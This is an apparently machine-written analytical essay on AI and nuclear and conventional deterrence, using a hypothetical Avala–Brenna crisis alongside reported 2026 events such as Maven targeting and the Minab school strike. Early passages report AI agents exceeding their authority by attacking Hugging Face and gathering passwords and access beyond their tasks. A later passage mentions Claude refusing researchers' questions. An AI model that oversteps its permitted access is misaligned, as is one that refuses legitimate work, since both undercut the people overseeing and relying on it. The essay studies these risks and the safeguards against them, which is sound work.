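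The staff trace it to rented computers in Avala. They could disconnect part of the network, which would remove the agent but leave a gap in their radar coverage during a standoff. If they leave the network connected, they cannot be sure the radar picture is genuine. Brenna's president therefore orders some mobile missiles out of their bases. Avala's satellites photograph the launchers leaving, and Avala's leaders, who know nothing about the agent, may take this as preparation for an attack.

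Brenna's president phones and accuses Avala of tampering with the radars. Avala's president truthfully denies it, but she would also deny it if she had given the order. Her most accurate answer would be that she does not know yet and will ask every AI company in the country. Asking them might take days, but AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese specialists think leaders might have only minutes to judge such an incident. The call might also not reach her. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023, and that the Chinese government may need days to agree on a response.

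Automated defenses could make the confusion worse. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity in a way that the other country mistakes for an attack. If Brenna's software automatically disabled the rented computers, and Avala's air force used the same rental company, each government would have apparent evidence that the other had struck first.

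Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This would rule out deliberately delegating such an attack to a machine. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face without authority. Governments would therefore also need barriers that work when an agent exceeds its authority.

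The incident, like a false alarm, is less dangerous if Brenna has submarines at sea that could retaliate without the radars, because Brenna can then disconnect the network and spend a week investigating.

### Spying and preparing to attack

To spy on NC3 or sabotage it, an intruder must first get in, learn how the network fits together and obtain passwords that will keep working. A spy may want to know whether Brenna is readying its missiles, while a saboteur wants to know which link to cut. Spying could even calm a crisis if it showed that Brenna was not preparing to launch. But a password that lets someone read a warning message may also let them change or delete it, so Avala could turn its spying into an attack without any further preparation that Brenna might notice.

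An AI agent makes the two even harder to distinguish, because it may gain access that its task does not require. OpenAI found that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee concluded, after a detailed investigation, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. An officer in a warning center who saw the same mapping would have no time to investigate and good reason to fear an attack.

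Suppose that in ordinary times Brenna's analysts assume that an intruder in the warning network has a 90% chance of being a spy, a 5% chance of preparing an attack and a 5% chance of being there by accident. They find that this intruder has mapped the network and copied passwords, which they would expect from 90% of spies, 90% of attackers and 60% of accidental intruders. The chance that the intruder is preparing an attack is still about 5%. During the standoff, the analysts might instead start from 60%, 30% and 10%, and the same evidence would leave the chance of an attack at about 31%. Almost all of the difference comes from the higher starting estimate, which reflects their fear rather than anything they found. If they took preparation for a cyberattack as a sign of a coming nuclear strike, they would now be just past the 30% threshold in the earlier example where striking first has little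 downside.

### Networks with two jobs

Many governments use some of the same radars, satellites and communication links for nuclear and conventional forces. Before a battle over the province, Avala might order an agent to disrupt Brenna's air defenses. If the radars in those defenses also detect nuclear missiles, Brenna would lose part of its nuclear warning, and its leaders might wonder whether Avala intended that. Avala's commanders might not know that the radars served both purposes, because Brenna would keep such details secret.

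An agent that explores widely is more likely to make this mistake. Suppose Brenna's air defense network has 200 computers and 10 of them also carry nuclear warnings. A careful human team that entered 5 computers at random would have about a 23% chance of touching at least one of those 10, while an agent that entered 30 would have about an 81% chance. Real intruders do not choose at random, but the British cyber agency has warned that these tools interact with almost everything they find, so the concern seems realistic.

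Brenna could build separate networks, so that an attack on its air defenses would not affect its nuclear warning system. This would be expensive and would show Avala which links to attack if it ever wanted to disable Brenna's nuclear forces. Brenna might accept that risk if it thought a misunderstanding was more likely than a deliberate disarming strike.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to military force

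States have so far rarely responded to cyber operations with military force, which gives some reason for calm. Around 2010, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and Iran did not respond with force. In 2024 the White House confirmed that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had compromised at least eight American telecommunications companies and intercepted the calls of some people in government and politics. The United States did not respond with force either. When the reported breaches at the CIA and FBI came up in an interview, President Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us." One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

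Governments have several reasons to hold back after a cyberattack. They spy on each other and expect to continue, most cyberattacks kill nobody, and victims can usually repair the damage. Uncertain attribution can also help, because a leader who does not want a war can say the investigation is still going on. AI agents may make that excuse easier to use, since an accident is now a believable explanation.

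That restraint may not carry over to NC3, because few of the known incidents involved anything like it. A president loses little by waiting for evidence about a stolen database, but waiting seems dangerous if she thinks the intruder might stop her from ordering retaliation. The public record is also incomplete, since governments rarely disclose intrusions into their most secret networks, including any that alarmed them.

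AI could also increase the number of incidents. Greig cites a Reuters report that firms that respond to cyberattacks had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Most of those were probably crimes with no chance of starting a war. But if each serious intrusion into a rival's military networks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the use of force, the total risk would be about 10% for a hundred intrusions and about 63% for a thousand. Even a hundred intrusions without a military response would be weak evidence of safety, because the risk could still be as high as about 3% per intrusion.

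## What recent wars show about AI and conventional deterrence

States have rarely answered a cyberattack with military force, but several now use AI to choose targets once a war has begun. American forces used it against Iran in 2026, Israel has used it in Gaza, and Ukraine uses it against Russia. These wars provide fairly good evidence of what the software does, but much weaker evidence of whether AI makes governments more willing to start a war.

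### What the Maven Smart System does

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets and plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir has been the main contractor since.

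Maven's parts do different jobs, though news reports often call all of them "AI". Image recognition programs pick out objects such as vehicles in satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each one. Data fusion puts these detections on one map with radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into Maven. Around the end of that year, Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which can answer an officer's questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

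An officer who selects a detected target gets a list of the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, ranked by distance, fuel and time. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. By his figures, software that did all the gathering would make an analyst about 33 times faster without improving anyone's judgment.

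Claude's part in the Iran war is harder to establish. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. Both accounts may be true, because other software in Maven could have produced the list. No public evidence shows how many strikes would have been different without the language model.

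### How much faster, and who measured it

The best known figure comes from American army exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the assessment compares staff numbers, not time. It also compares an exercise with a real war, in which the enemy hides and shoots back.

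Other claims come from people with an interest in the system. An anonymous official at the agency that produced Maven's image recognition models told the journalist Katrina Manson that those models made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further fivefold gain. Together, those gains would make targeting fifty times faster. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites a report that Maven's capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. This is also about a fiftyfold increase, so it may be the same claim rather than a second measurement. Shyam Sankar, technology chief at Palantir, which sells Maven, said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and took one person two weeks in 2026. That would cut the labor by a factor of 650 to 1,300. Sankar also called Iran the first large operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars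 Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

Strike counts are easier to interpret. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, many of which planners had prepared before the war. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, something else limited the campaign, perhaps the supply of aircraft, missiles or targets worth hitting.

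### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings a year later. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database planners used to choose targets.

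Early accounts mostly cleared the software. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime", and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from old data. A later Bloomberg report, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, said the Pentagon's internal investigation had found a larger role for AI. Some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also reduced its teams for preventing civilian harm, and nobody from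 those teams had reviewed the site.

These findings are compatible. Maven seems to have worked as designed, but some officers took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. Kahn and colleagues describe this form of automation bias as an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Their experiment measured how often cadets accepted wrong advice, so it is of little use for judging a case in which the software gave no warning.

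Striking faster also causes more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve one target in 500. A force that strikes 50 targets a day makes one mistake every ten days, while one that strikes 1,000 makes two a day. If the faster pace leaves less time for checking and the error rate rises to one in 200, the faster force makes five a day. Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. It might catch the next outdated record, but it could also give officers another reason not to check the intelligence themselves.

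### Gaza and Ukraine

In Gaza, Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets. Lavender searches information about people to identify suspected militants, a different task from recognizing a vehicle in a picture. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers often had only seconds to check a person Lavender had flagged. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later newspaper article, think this claim was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. They mention this only in a footnote and do not examine the wider controversy.

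When fighters are a small part of the population, the level of confidence required to flag someone strongly affects the share of flagged people who are civilians. Suppose a city has a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A program that flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else produces a list of 36,700 people, 26% of them civilians. A stricter setting that flags only 60% of the fighters and 0.1% of everyone else reduces the civilian share to about 5%. Commanders choose the setting, so they are responsible for it. Even the stricter list includes 970 civilians, whose survival depends on how carefully somebody checks each name.

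Ukraine uses the programs Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine reports from drones and other sensors and recommend what to do. Some of its attack drones also use image recognition to keep following a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Neither use requires a language model. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes drone warfare in Ukraine as having grown so much that it became a different kind of warfare. But human pilots still steer most of the drones, so the number in use is a poor measure of how much the war depends on AI.

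### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Since December 2025, GenAI.mil has given Pentagon staff commercial language models for everyday tasks. Models on classified networks support operations, and for a time Claude was the only one in Maven. American forces also reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. The Pentagon has published little about how often staff use either kind of model for important decisions.

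Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court filing, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but accepts that the military must make operational decisions. In March 2026, days after the war with Iran began, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Pentagon contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

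In August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the first designation requires a bad motive, whereas the appeals court read the law behind the second as requiring only a reasonable concern. The Pentagon had argued that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which Anthropic later fixed. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case,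 and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The dispute shows that a government can use an AI system in war even when it is about to ban the supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI company and could not easily switch to another on classified networks. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for those networks. Having several suppliers would protect the Pentagon if one withdrew, but officers would have to learn the weaknesses of several models.

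### What is known about China and Russia

Chinese leaders call their plan to build AI into military operations "intelligentization". RAND (2026) studied Chinese military publications and statements up to mid-2025 and found that the army sees AI as central to matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Such documents show what officers want and worry about, but not whether the equipment works. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record to compare with the plans.

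Russia has a combat record, but much of what outsiders know about it comes from its enemy, Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a new Russian attack drone carried an Nvidia processor for recognizing targets. Kahn and colleagues list Russia, China and the United States among the countries experimenting with decision-support systems in their command structures, but this does not show how far each country has got.

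### Why attackers hold back

Deterrence without nuclear weapons depends mostly on how an attacker expects the war to go. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1983 that it tends to fail when the attacker expects to win quickly with few losses, and to hold when they expect a long war of attrition. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits this argument, because Russia's leaders apparently expected to take Kyiv within days.

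Suppose Brenna would gain 40 by seizing Avala's border province quickly, but would lose 30 if the war dragged on. Attacking is the better choice only if the chance of a quick victory is above 30 divided by 70, or about 43%. If Brenna's generals put that chance at 35%, they should advise against war. A targeting system that raised the chance to 50%, or merely led the generals to believe it had, would reverse their advice.

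The Iran war gives reason to doubt such confidence. In the opening attacks, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets and Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader. Five weeks later the White House was still counting strikes. Software can help an army destroy more buildings and launchers in a day, but it cannot predict how much destruction will make the other government give in. A government that mistakes the number of targets struck for progress might start a war it cannot finish quickly.

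Faster targeting can also help the defender. If 200 of Brenna's vehicles need 20 hours to reach the provincial capital and Avala can destroy 2 an hour, 160 arrive. If Avala uses AI to destroy 8 an hour, only 40 arrive. Avala would need 320 missiles to make those 160 hits if half of them missed. Brenna could also use its own targeting software to destroy three-quarters of Avala's launchers before the vehicles set off, which would bring the rate back down to 2 an hour. Launchers that can be destroyed this way would give both sides a reason to strike first, as vulnerable nuclear missiles do.

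### Large numbers of cheap drones

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides AI's effect on war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. For the first contest, ScienceBlog reports that RAND used a mathematical model from the First World War to show how a larger force of cheap drones could beat a smaller force of better ones.

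In the best known version of that model, every drone can attack any drone on the other side. A force's strength is then the effectiveness of each drone multiplied by the square of the number of drones. If Avala has 100 drones that are each four times as effective as Brenna's, its strength is 4 × 100², or 40,000. Brenna can match that with 200 drones. With 300, its strength is 90,000, and it wins with about 224 left. If the drones instead meet one at a time, for example in a narrow valley, strength rises only in proportion to numbers. Avala's strength is then 400 to Brenna's 300, so Avala should win.

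AI could let a country fly more drones at once than it has pilots for. If Brenna has 300 drones but only 50 trained pilots, it can use the other 250 at the same time only if software can fly them and keep them from all attacking the same target. Ukraine's experience with piloted drones does not show that software can do this reliably while an enemy is jamming the drones.

Cheap weapons can hurt a much stronger opponent even without advanced AI. On 1 March an Iranian one-way attack drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that American and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks, but nobody detected that drone. If defenders stop 95% of 400 drones, 20 still get through. A weaker country can therefore threaten punishment at fairly low cost. But such attacks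 may not stop an invasion, and Iran's drones did not deter the United States from going to war.

Drones probably strengthen denial on land more than they weaken it. An invader has to move vehicles and supplies through open country, where drones can see and hit them, while defenders can stay under cover. Both armies in Ukraine have found it dangerous to gather vehicles near the front. But drones also make it hard for the defender to retake lost ground. A government that seized territory in the first few days might keep it, so cheap drones deter best if the defender has them in place before the attack.

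### Finding, hiding and command

An attacker who wants a quick victory also needs surprise, and AI makes it harder to gather an army in secret. But decoys can fool AI, as they can in a search for nuclear missiles, and *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defense paper from 2021, expects "find and fool" to be AI's main use in war for some time. If Avala has 50 real missile batteries and 150 decoys that Brenna's software cannot tell apart from them, 100 accurate missiles will destroy only 25 real batteries on average. The decoys could help deter Brenna if its generals know that some of their targets might be fake. If the generals trust the software completely, the decoys will save some of Avala's batteries but will not prevent the war.

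Minab shows that a targeting system can pass on false information because a database entry is old, without anyone trying to deceive it. Brenna could exploit this by moving equipment from sites Avala has already listed into buildings Avala believes are civilian, but that would endanger the people in those buildings.

The RAND report advises the American military to look for ways to use AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Mission command means telling junior officers what to achieve and letting them decide how. That advice is a reason for caution about Maven, which combines information from many places in one system. If Brenna could jam or hack such a system in the first hour of a war, Avala's officers would need to keep fighting without it. Brenna would have less hope of a quick victory if it knew they could.

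In *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels expects that in the near term AI will do more to complete an older change in warfare, the joining of sensors to precise long-range weapons, than to start a new one. Maven fits that description because its users find and strike the same kinds of target as before, but faster and with fewer people.

### How far the evidence from Iran reaches

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed in Iran. Some errors are also more likely to become public than others, since a strike on a school leaves witnesses and missile fragments, while a missile wasted on an empty warehouse may leave no public record. Even for the Minab school strike, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay a report that had been nearly complete for months.

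Even with better disclosure, Maven's effect on the campaign against Iran would be hard to isolate, because nobody can rerun the campaign without it and American forces also had far better aircraft and intelligence than their opponent. There is also no public evidence that Maven influenced the decision to go to war. Wars that deterrence prevented are even harder to study, because governments that decide not to attack rarely explain why.

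The war in Ukraine is a fairer test of AI against an enemy that adapts, because both sides jam drones and change their software constantly. If Ukraine released the records, researchers could compare units that received a program such as Delta early with similar units that received it later. The comparison would show whether the program helped units fight, but not whether a stronger Ukrainian defense would have deterred Russia in 2022.

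No two great powers with advanced military AI have yet fought each other. In a war between the United States and China, each side would attack the satellites and communication links that the other's targeting systems need, and would try to corrupt the other's data. Iran could do much less of this. A planner who used the first day of the war in Iran to estimate the chance of a quick victory over China would probably overestimate it, and such overestimates make conventional deterrence fail.

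## What states have promised about human control

The governments that might fight each other with advanced AI have promised, in varying terms, to keep people in charge of it. These promises show a government's declared policy, and breaking them might embarrass it, but they cannot show how its command centers work or what its leaders would do in a war.

### Seven of the nine nuclear powers

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements on human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries. It lists none from North Korea, or from Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

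| Country | What it has said | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use | May 2026 |
| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever AI it uses | June 2022 |
| France | With Britain and the United States, it will keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions | August 2022 |
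| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | 2026 |
| China | With the United States, it affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | November 2024 |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | February 2026 |
| Pakistan | It supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 |

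The American, British and French wording is the broadest because it covers the steps that inform a leader's decision as well as those that carry it out. The US Congress chose a narrower principle in its defense law for 2025. It protects "positive human actions" only in executing the president's decisions, so an AI system could prepare the whole case for a launch without violating it.

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed on the Chinese wording at a meeting on 16 November 2024. The agreement carries some weight because the two countries are rivals, but it applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 added that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, a phrase that leaves open which systems are relevant.

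Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The complaint is reasonable, though "a decisive role" is no more precise. Since 2012 the Pentagon has defined "in the loop" to mean that a person must select and authorize the specific targets. Someone "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve the attack. These terms suit a single weapon better than a president's decision that depends on dozens of warning and planning systems, and the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions of their own. Perry World House points out that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. A later leader could therefore change the policy without breaking a treaty.

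### A resolution that no nuclear power supported

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including any parts that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and asks them to report voluntarily to UN bodies on how they carry out those policies. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

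The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

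The United States, Britain and France, three of the resolution's opponents, had jointly promised human control in August 2022. Russia made its own statement about nuclear weapons in 2026, after the vote. All four governments may still mean what they said, because the resolution goes further than their statements. It covers the whole command network and describes human control as a stopgap until countries eliminate nuclear weapons.

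UN records reveal little about the nuclear powers' reasons. According to an automatic transcript, the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate explained several other nuclear votes but not this one, and referred to a joint statement with Britain and France for the remaining resolutions. That statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), calls the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the foundation for achieving a world without nuclear weapons. The three governments may have preferred to discuss nuclear policy under that treaty, where they have a recognized status, rather than in an assembly where most members have no nuclear weapons.

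The United States was blunter about a separate resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported a year earlier and now opposed. It warned against a "global governance regime designed to institute centralised control over a critical technology" (quoted in Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The same objection may have influenced its vote on nuclear command, but the record does not confirm that.

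Some countries without nuclear weapons had doubts too. Japan abstained because it wanted the text to strike a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor, but complained that the text didn't deal with what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, and that one paragraph confused ordinary digital faults with faults specific to AI. Egypt said that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear powers still didn't support the text.

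### The White House summit and the Shenzhen understanding

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. On 21 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he and China's vice premier had agreed on a formal AI dialogue and an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he also wanted the two countries to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who work for no government.

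President Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government said that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks that sentence echoes the 2024 statement, which suggests that the idea has survived a change of American president.

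On 10 November Bessent said that the United States and China were still establishing the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the same speech, in which he said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. On 20 November Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him stating two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. If Avala's air defense software shot down a single drone by itself, it would break the first, broader rule but probably not the second.

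No written statement from the talks includes the US-China understanding on human control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The understanding is therefore best treated as one American official's description of a conversation, and that official runs the Treasury, not the armed forces that would have to follow the rule.

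Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for a "peace declaration". The three reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists the declaration's four points, none of which concerns AI.

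### Two more years on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva two days after that declaration. They were held under a 1980 convention that restricts conventional weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Countries instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

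About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the experts' instructions, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says the conference settled on "develop".

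The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference. But the convention covers conventional weapons, so even a strict treaty would not directly limit AI in nuclear command. It could still reduce the risk that autonomous weapons attack nuclear sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, a danger that Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns of in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

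### What a president could still leave to machines

Suppose Avala promises that only its president can order a nuclear launch. She could keep that promise while software did most of the work.

A program might report to her that Brenna's missiles are on their way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that a false report like this could lead to nuclear war even if a person makes the final decision. The American wording seems to address this by requiring a human in the loop for "informing" the president, but it does not specify whether an officer reading the program's conclusion aloud would be enough.

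Software might also write the list of options. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will choose from a list that leaves out more creative solutions. If the list contains three kinds of strike, the president may not think of phoning Brenna's government. The software might also choose the targets within each option. The president could then approve a "limited strike on military bases" without realizing that one of the bases houses Brenna's nuclear command, and Brenna could mistake the strike for an attempt to disarm it.

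A leader could also decide in advance by ordering a machine to retaliate whenever its sensors detect nuclear explosions. A human would then have made a decision, perhaps months before the launch. India's wording could be read to allow this. The UN resolution is harder to reconcile with such an order because it says that AI systems must not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

Finally, Avala could require an officer to confirm everything the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on what must remain under human control, commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. Avala could check for this by planting false recommendations in its exercises. If officers approved 38 of 40 false recommendations, their review would be adding very little.

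### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Avala might show inspectors a version of its software that waits for human approval, then install another after they leave. The switch can take minutes and leave the building and its computers unchanged, whereas a missile silo takes months to build and stays where it is.

Suppose inspectors visit without warning on four random days a year. If Avala needs 180 days to build an illegal silo, the inspectors have about a 93% chance of arriving during the work. If Avala runs forbidden software for only five days during a crisis, which could be the only days that matter, the inspectors have about a 5% chance of arriving while it is running.

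More access would solve only part of the problem. Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of an approved program and later check that the file had not changed, without reading its code. But they would also have to establish that the computer was running that file and that no other machine could send the same orders. Avala would be reluctant to let them inspect its nuclear command network, since a rival that understood the network could attack it more easily. Even with full access, inspectors would struggle to predict how a large AI model would behave in a crisis unlike any it had been tested on.

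Human control depends partly on habit and authority, which inspectors cannot determine from code either. Counting the officers in a command center would not show whether they dared to overrule the AI system.

### Measures that might still help

One objection to promises that nobody can check is that they bind only honest states. If Avala keeps such a promise and Brenna breaks it, Avala may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. This objection is serious when keeping the promise means giving up an advantage, but weaker when a precaution protects the country that takes it, whatever its rival does.

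Lonergan describes the planned incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It does not limit anyone's AI and has no means of enforcement, so neither side loses much if the other misuses it. Its main benefit would be speed, since in a case like the 2026 intrusions by runaway agents, a victim could quickly learn that no government had ordered the attack.

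The warning would have to be believable, though. Suppose Brenna thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also that Avala would send an early warning for 80% of accidents and, as cover, for 10% of attacks. An early warning would then raise the probability that the intrusion was an accident to 89%. If Avala sent false warnings for 60% of its attacks, the probability would rise to only 57%. Avala therefore has some reason to be honest, since lying would make its true warnings less useful later. Avala also cannot use the channel to report an accident that its government has not yet discovered.

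Governments might agree on areas where AI must not act, most obviously NC3. Kimball suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers inside command systems that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. Avala could benefit from a barrier in its own network even if Brenna had none, because it would protect Avala from its own software. Promising not to send AI agents into Brenna's NC3, however, would require Avala to give up possible intelligence or sabotage and trust Brenna to do the same. The promise might still be worthwhile if both states feared a misunderstanding more than they valued the access, and it would at least make an intrusion harder to excuse as ordinary spying.

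Shared testing standards would be easier to discuss. Perry World House points out that much military AI has commercial origins, so some of the tests are already public and governments can refer to them without revealing secret programs. It also argues that rapid technical change is a smaller obstacle than critics suppose, since armed forces take years to absorb new tools. An agreement reached now could therefore influence how they adopt them. But Avala could test one model in public and deploy another in secret, or adapt the approved model until the test results no longer applied. Even then, exchanging methods might help both countries find faults in their own systems, though they would have to avoid showing each other exactly how those systems fail.

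Giving leaders more time to decide would guard against bad advice and false warnings from any source, including sources that no promise about AI covers. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Inspectors could check some steps, such as whether Avala stored its warheads away from its missiles, but they could not confirm that its president had abandoned launch on warning. Avala might also start reuniting warheads and missiles during a crisis, which Brenna could mistake for preparations to strike. Waiting to retaliate would be risky for a country with vulnerable silos, and it would probably not agree to this until it had moved some of its weapons to submarines or trucks, which could take years.
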